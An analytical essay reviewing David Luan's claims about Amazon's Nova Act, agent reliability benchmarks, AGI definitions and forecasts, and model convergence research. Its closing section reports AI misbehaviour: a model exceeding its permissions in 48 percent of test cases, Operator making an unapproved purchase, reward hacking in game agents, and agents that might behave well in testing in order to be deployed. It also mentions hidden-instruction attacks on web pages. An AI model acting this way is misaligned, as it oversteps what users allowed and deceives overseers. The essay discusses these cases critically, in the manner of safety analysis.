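Luan's figure of 60 percent for other agents was reasonable at the time. *Online-Mind2Web*, a compilation by the software vendor Steel of scores on a test of web tasks, lists several agents from 2025 at between 55 and 57 percent. One of them, Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7, completed 90.4 percent of the easy tasks, 49.0 percent of the medium ones and 32.4 percent of the hard ones. An agent with an average in this range could therefore match Amazon's headline figure if it only had to do easy tasks. These averages are also out of date, since Steel later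 listed a leading score of 97.0 percent for a system from the company Browser Use.

At the general release in December, Amazon stated the same result more broadly in one announcement than in another. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* promised "over 90% task reliability at scale". Amazon's press release attributed the 90 percent to workflows "built by early customers", which is the safer reading. Neither announcement gave the number of customers, workflows or attempts behind the figure. In the service card, Amazon tells customers to measure reliability themselves because results vary by workflow.

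An agent that is 90 percent reliable also fails ten times as often as Luan's target allows. Sola Systems, which automates office work for other companies, told Amazon that its processes run hundreds of thousands of times a month and that errors "aren't acceptable". At 90 percent, every 100,000 runs would produce 10,000 failures, so Sola presumably does much better or has other ways of catching mistakes. After Luan left, Amazon said that automation becomes useful to businesses once reliability exceeds 90 percent.

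Amazon also said in December that Nova Act outperformed other models on REAL Bench, a test that uses copies of well-known websites. The original version, presented in *REAL*, has 112 tasks, and the best model at the time completed 41 percent of them. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* database does not support Amazon's claim. It ranks Nova Act eighth with 63.5 percent, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 74.7 percent and just ahead of GPT-5 with 61.8 percent. Some results are missing from the database, so the agents may not all have attempted the same tasks, and the ranking is only a rough guide.

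Nova Act completed about 64 percent of the tasks on a public test, according to the Stanford figure, while Amazon's customers reported 90 percent or more. Customers choose jobs that suit the agent and are unlikely to deploy it if it keeps failing in trials. They also adjust the instructions, for weeks if necessary, then run the same job repeatedly. On a public test, the agent gets varied tasks without such preparation. These differences, rather than a better agent, could explain most of the gap between Luan's 95 and 60 percent.

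A fair comparison would give several agents the same customer workflows and give developers equal time to tune each one. The closest evidence to that is customer statements in Amazon's own publicity. The travel company Navan said other computer-use tools had failed to fill in payment forms for different hotels, and the testing company Katalon said Nova Act was consistently more accurate than the alternatives it tried. These statements are some evidence, although Amazon was unlikely to publish unfavorable ones. Independent tests on real business software are scarce, and Ashizawa's test covered only the preset demonstration.

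None of these success rates measures resistance to malicious pages, and AWS warns that it cannot guarantee Nova Act will block every attack that hides instructions in a web page.

### Consistency over repeated runs

AWS reports Nova Act's test scores as an average, typically of five runs, which also may not show how the agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. An average of 90 percent could mean that nine out of ten workflows always work and the tenth never does, so a company can leave out the tenth and trust the rest. It could also mean that every workflow fails one time in ten, so the company can't fully trust any of them.

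Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured this difference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. A model's consistency on a task was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, while four successes out of five give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

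Consistency was low for every model. The researchers combined consistency, resistance to small changes and the ability to predict success into an overall score. Over two years of releases, that score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones, even though the models became much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

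Most of the models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding. Many had more trouble when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, which helps explain why Nova Act's developers spend so much time on wording. The newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall. But on the general tasks they had not become better at identifying which attempts had failed, and an agent must detect a failure before it can hand the task over to a person.

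The study largely supports Luan's view that better models will not automatically be reliable, but it used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and did not include Nova Act. An agent that always fails at a task also counts as perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only with a high success rate. The researchers conclude that an agent with a 90 percent success rate and unpredictable failures may be a good assistant but unacceptable for unattended work. By that standard, Amazon's headline figure is not enough for the jobs Luan had in mind unless checks or people catch the failures.

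### Alexa Plus

In Luan's best-known consumer example, a user with a broken toilet asks Alexa Plus, the version of Amazon's voice assistant rebuilt on generative AI, to find a plumber. Alexa Plus opens a browser on a remote computer, and Nova Act uses it to book a plumber through Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services.

Luan called this the first production web agent that anyone had shipped, "if I remember correctly". OpenAI had released Operator, which also used websites on a person's behalf, in January 2025, a month before Amazon announced Alexa Plus. Operator worked on real websites with real money, and Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which it made a purchase without the user's approval. Luan could argue that Operator was not a production product because OpenAI called it a research preview, but Amazon used the same label for Nova Act in March 2025, when Nova Act was already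 part of Alexa Plus. Luan was right to hedge, because his claim depends on a very narrow meaning of "production".

Heath told Luan that early users found Alexa Plus much better than the old Alexa but "still brittle", and asked whether its millions of devices were the real training ground for the lab's agents. Luan didn't dispute the complaint, but replied that Alexa Plus was "just one of many customers" and that Amazon's internal teams offered many other workflows to learn from.

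That was a fair answer for Nova Act. Alexa Plus uses it only when a company doesn't offer a more direct connection between its software and Amazon's. Most of what people ask Alexa to do, such as playing music or switching on a light, never involves a web browser. Complaints about Alexa Plus are therefore weak evidence about Nova Act, as its popularity would be. Amazon's announcements give no success rate for bookings like the plumber's.

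By October 2026, Alexa Plus was free for all Amazon Prime members, who could use it on Echo speakers, tablets, a phone app and the web, according to Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Hood (2026), in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, praised its more natural conversation and its integration with Amazon's Fire TV. But Schmid (2026), in *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices*, listed erratic performance, privacy worries and intrusive advertising, though that article concerned Alexa devices in general.

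A German reviewer, Martin Thalberg, switched Alexa Plus off after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he wrote that Amazon had made Alexa cleverer but spoiled the things that used to work. He had mainly wanted it for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio. This is one person's experience, but it fits Luan's argument about dull tasks, because Thalberg valued the old Alexa for doing a few simple things that worked.

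### Chat and the shared canvas

Luan also thought that chat was the wrong way to work with an agent. He compared it to helping his father, whom he described as smart and well-intentioned, who often phones him with questions about an iPad. Luan can't see the screen, so he has to ask which menu is open and what a certain switch is doing. This is slow even though both of them are competent.

Luan wanted people and agents to work side by side on a "shared canvas" that both could see and change, whereas in a chat the user hands over a task and waits for an answer. He thought the industry had shown little imagination about alternatives to chat. He expected product, interface and model design to become much more closely connected.

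The iPad story only partly supports this. The main problem on those phone calls is that Luan can't see his father's screen, and screen sharing would solve most of it even if they kept talking. An agent that can see the page doesn't have that problem, even when the user instructs it through a chat box.

Browser agents have developed along roughly those lines. Heath mentioned Perplexity's Comet, which has an assistant beside the web page that can read it and act on it. OpenAI's Atlas, released two months after the interview, used a similar arrangement. These products partly resemble Luan's canvas, because the user and the agent share a page and the user can step in at any point. But people still mostly direct them by typing into a chat panel.

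Desktop agents have moved further from his idea. With Anthropic's Cowork, released in January 2026, a user chooses a folder, describes the result they want and can leave the agent to work on the files. Luan thought the industry relied too much on this kind of delegation. It becomes more attractive as agents improve, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes needs less supervision.

Luan's own product was also built for delegation. From the start, Amazon promoted Nova Act as something a developer could run in the background without a visible browser, and one of its first demonstrations ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday. A canvas adds little to a recurring order like that. It is more useful for writing a report or planning a wedding, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft.

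Amazon has since built something closer to what Luan described for office work. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Luan left, *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026) announced a workspace with shared documents where employees can work with colleagues and AI agents.

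## What Luan expected of AGI, and when

In March 2025 Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". The strength of that claim depends on what he meant by general intelligence. He and Heath discussed three definitions.

When Luan worked at OpenAI, the company defined AGI as a system that could outperform humans at economically valuable tasks. Luan called this an "almost doomer" goal, a doomer being someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He disliked its focus on replacing people. He defined AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they want on a computer, and also described it as a universal teammate for office workers. Heath had just heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, give reporters a third definition. Altman said he now thought of AGI as a model that can improve itself.

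Luan's definition is closer to OpenAI's than he suggested. If a model can do whatever a worker delegates to it, an employer can delegate the same tasks to it without the worker. The word "help" also makes the definition easy to meet, since a chatbot that gives decent advice already helps with most things people do on a computer.

Luan had set a stricter standard six months earlier. In a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025), he said the model should be able to do anything useful that a person does on a computer and should learn a new task as fast as a human generalist. These two tests are much better for judging his forecasts.

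### Whether self-improvement matters

Luan was unimpressed by Altman's definition. He told Heath that self-improvement was "interesting, but to what end", and that he didn't really care about it except as a scientist. He wanted to build the most useful form of the technology and give it to everyone.

This answer is unconvincing because AI research is done on a computer, so a model that met Luan's definition could do a large part of it, even if no one had made self-improvement the goal. Self-improvement would also affect how soon models gain every other ability, and how long people have to test each new model before the next one replaces it.

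METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away and expects that it would probably go very badly, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong. The estimates are also hard to check, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

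People who run this research also take the risk seriously. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Luan gave a partial reply to Unsupervised Learning, not to Heath. He expected AGI to spread slowly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *f* of some work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Luan applied the idea to society, where people would need time to accept the new tools and reorganise around them, but it also applies to research. If AI made 80 percent of research ten times faster, research overall would go only about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 percent took no time, research would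 go only five times faster.

OpenAI's own figures show uneven gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

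Bottlenecks of this kind may well prevent a sudden explosion, but they don't justify Luan's indifference. If progress were twice as fast, a model that would have been two years away would arrive in one. Safety researchers would have half as long to prepare, and would get less done unless their own work sped up equally.

### S-curves and the supposed slowdown

In the interview, Luan himself asked whether GPT-5 foreshadowed a slowdown in progress on AI models, and said "100 percent I think the answer is no". Heath nevertheless says in the introduction that Luan will explain why he thinks progress has slowed. Heath was perhaps thinking of Luan's remarks that the leading models were becoming alike and that one source of improvement had become harder to exploit.

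Luan pictured progress as a series of S-curves. A new method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as the easy gains run out. Pretraining was the first curve, and he thought it still produced gains, though less easily. RL with verifiable rewards was the second. He expected agents, trained by practice in gyms, to be the third.

He was right that there was no slowdown. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, although it warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. More recent evidence comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons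 on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Those figures don't measure reliability. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, while Luan wanted agents that fail one time in a hundred.

It is less clear that agents were a separate curve. Most of the measured gains are on tasks with checkable answers, which belong to Luan's second curve. He thought agents that learn without such checks could bring Amazon to the frontier, but the record there is weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring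 philosophical arguments.

The second result bears on how Luan hoped to train such agents. He told Unsupervised Learning that models are better at judging whether an answer is good than at producing one. Training could use this by having a model keep trying until it judged its own answer to be good, even in fields like law and medicine. That can work only where the model judges well, and the philosophy test suggests that it doesn't always. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this limit may be temporary.

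### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Luan thought the most interesting thing about GPT-5 was how similar the leading models had become in ability. He explained this to Heath with an idea from Phillip Isola, a former OpenAI colleague who is now a professor at MIT. In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Luan compared training data to the shadows, since a video of someone walking in the woods captures only part of the world. He said that as models improve and learn from more data, they should all arrive at the same picture of the one reality behind the data.

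Isola's research team tested something narrower in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. The team compared vision models with language models using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest representations in the vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in the language model, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Three matches would give a score of 0.3.

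Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models. But their agreement score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that was strong or weak agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled each other more.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect convergence. It assumes that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, so two pictures occur close together in time exactly as often as their captions do. Some models learn to treat observations *a* and *b* as similar according to log(*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)), which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Those probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model of this kind would learn the same similarities. Real data don't meet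 the assumption. The paper's example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph.

Later work has weakened the evidence considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on such comparisons even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and a model with more layers has more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger et al. shuffled the pairs many times and measured how much agreement arose by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were neighbours.

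In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned whether shared neighbours showed real agreement between models. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so two models might both match a car with another car only because nothing was closer. With millions of pictures, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that the link between a language model's strength and its agreement with vision models levels off for recent models.

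By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for convergence "already overwhelming", though it doubts that the models and their capacity alone can explain it. The most defensible reading is that vision and language models share broad categories, such as cars and birds, but there is little sign that they share a detailed picture of the world.

Luan was comparing language models with each other, and this part of his claim holds up better. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew. But this agreement was between the models' representations, not their abilities. Other studies that Koepke and colleagues cite found that models can behave alike while differing internally, so equal performance does not show that two models have discovered the same reality.

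Luan had also given a simpler explanation in February 2025. He told Unsupervised Learning that he used to expect a lab's early lead to compound, but had seen little of this because "people are all trying relatively similar ideas". Similar methods and similar data would produce similar models even if the Platonic representation hypothesis were false.

### How the forecasts turned out

Luan's firmest forecast was about his own team. He told Heath that large-scale practice in gyms would lead to "a bit of a 'GPT for RL agents' moment". When Heath asked whether it was one year away or two, Luan answered, "Honestly, I think we're sub-one year", a period that ended in August 2026.

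Luan didn't define what a GPT-3 moment for agents would be. GPT-3 mattered because one model could attempt many tasks without separate training for each, so the equivalent would presumably be a single agent that works across most software. In February 2025, Luan had described a more demanding milestone on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. He wanted a training recipe that could take any task and produce, within days, an agent that did it perfectly.

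The forecast failed for Amazon on either reading. The company put Nova Act on general sale that year but announced no such breakthrough. In July it closed the lab where Luan had expected one, as PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon* reported.

Other companies came much closer. OSWorld-Verified tests agents on 369 real desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings, and gentic.news lists the human success rate as 72.4 percent. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general model, had reached 86.0 percent, and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent led with 90.2 percent, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Fable 5's result came from a single run, so it does not show how consistent the model was.

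Agents have more room to improve on OSWorld 2.0, a harder version of the test. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent when agents get partial credit, but at 41.7 percent when only fully completed tasks count. Simular AI's agent drops further, from 73.0 to about 28 percent. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run, so the two agents' results are not directly comparable. But both score much lower on full completion, which is what customers usually need.

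Speed has improved as well. Luan had complained that browser agents took four times as long as they should. OpenAI reported that on OSWorld 2.0, with simulated delays, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, needed about 75 minutes. Astra also scored higher, with 72.6 percent to Sol's 65.7 percent when partial credit was counted.

Luan could reasonably discount all these numbers. He told Heath that benchmarks had become like the megapixel counts of early digital cameras, which were a poor guide to the quality of the photographs. Still, a loose version of his forecast seems to have come true for Anthropic and OpenAI, though nobody has publicly met the stricter milestone. It is also unclear how much Luan's kind of training contributed, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in pretraining, RL and alignment together.

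Luan also said that language models were converging in ability but agents were not, a claim that has held up well. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* shows a wide spread among models given the same limit on the number of steps. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.8 percent, and Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 scored 14.4 percent. Some of that spread reflects the models' general strength, but companies were clearly not all getting the same results from agents.

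His other forecasts are much harder to score. Luan said that "if you believe" AGI is "two to five years" away, that is not much time and a lab has to move fast. Quoted without that condition, the range sounds like a prediction. He added that some people were becoming more optimistic and others less, and that it didn't matter. Anyone who treats the range as his own forecast can't begin judging it until at least August 2027.

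In February 2026 he came closer to giving his own view when he wrote in his departure post that AGI was "so close", GeekWire reported. He gave neither a date nor a definition. A year earlier he had told Unsupervised Learning that AGI was "really not super far away". AGI had arguably arrived by December 2026 under the loose definition he gave Heath, but not under his strict one, because even the best agents failed to finish many ordinary computer tasks.

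Luan also bet that within five years, by August 2030, there would be six or seven more product forms as important as chatbots and coding assistants. He advised people choosing a job to look for them. The bet has no rule for what counts as a new form. For example, a desktop agent that works through a folder of files could count as one, or as a coding assistant for people who don't code.

Heath also asked whether AI researchers were building their own replacements. Luan said the field would "definitely" expand, but places on the best-funded projects would stay limited because members of large teams get in each other's way. He did not consider what would happen if agents took over much of the work. OpenAI's figures suggest that this is starting to happen, but a lab with an agent that completes nearly half of the short tasks it receives could hire fewer people or run more projects.

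### Reliability is not safety

Luan and Heath discussed danger almost entirely in terms of mistakes. Heath worried that a model with access to his bank account might make things up, and Luan proposed better training as the answer. They did not discuss agents with goals their developers never intended, people who use agents to do harm, human oversight or regulation, and Heath did not ask about these directly. The only other possible harm they discussed was emotional attachment, after users protested when OpenAI withdrew an older model. Luan said he had seen Google employees grow attached to an internal chatbot in 2020 and was not surprised.

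A reliable agent completes the task it is given, so its reliability is good only if the task is good. Luan's best example of a true agent was one that runs a drug-discovery laboratory, reading the literature, choosing experiments and repeating them until it succeeds. If that agent worked 99 percent of the time, it would be just as reliable for someone who wanted a poison. A safe agent would have to refuse that request, but the refusal would count as a failure in an ordinary success rate.

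An agent can also complete a legitimate task by unacceptable means. OpenAI tested what its models do when a task is very hard or impossible, basing the test on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the safeguards OpenAI used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Sol was one of the best computer-use models of its day, but it still didn't reliably stay within its permissions. Astra is more capable and better behaved, which suggests that developers can improve capability and behavior together, but they have to test for both.

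Unintended goals are harder to detect. An agent with such a goal might complete every task in testing because doing so would get it deployed. Luan planned to make agents dependable enough to leave alone, but that reliability could make the problem worse, since people stop checking work that is nearly always right.

None of this shows that Luan thinks safety is unimportant. According to *David Luan*, a profile on the site CEO Interviews, the research he oversaw at OpenAI included safety and policy. The profile also describes his concern about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He thought lawmakers' poor understanding of AI made that easier. His concern doesn't show which rules he would support.

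His other interviews add little. The chapters in the first 35 minutes of *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, recorded while he ran Adept, cover Adept's funding, its research and the balance between reliability, cost and speed, but none covers safety. He told Unsupervised Learning that an agent must learn that "the delete button is probably dangerous", which is again about avoiding mistakes. He also expected some companies to want separate models for policy reasons. A bank, for example, would not want what one division's model had learned to leak into another's.

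In the interview, Luan recalled early OpenAI agents that learned to finish video games by glitching through walls, and offered this as proof that AI can have original ideas. It is also a clear example of reward hacking, which he did not mention.
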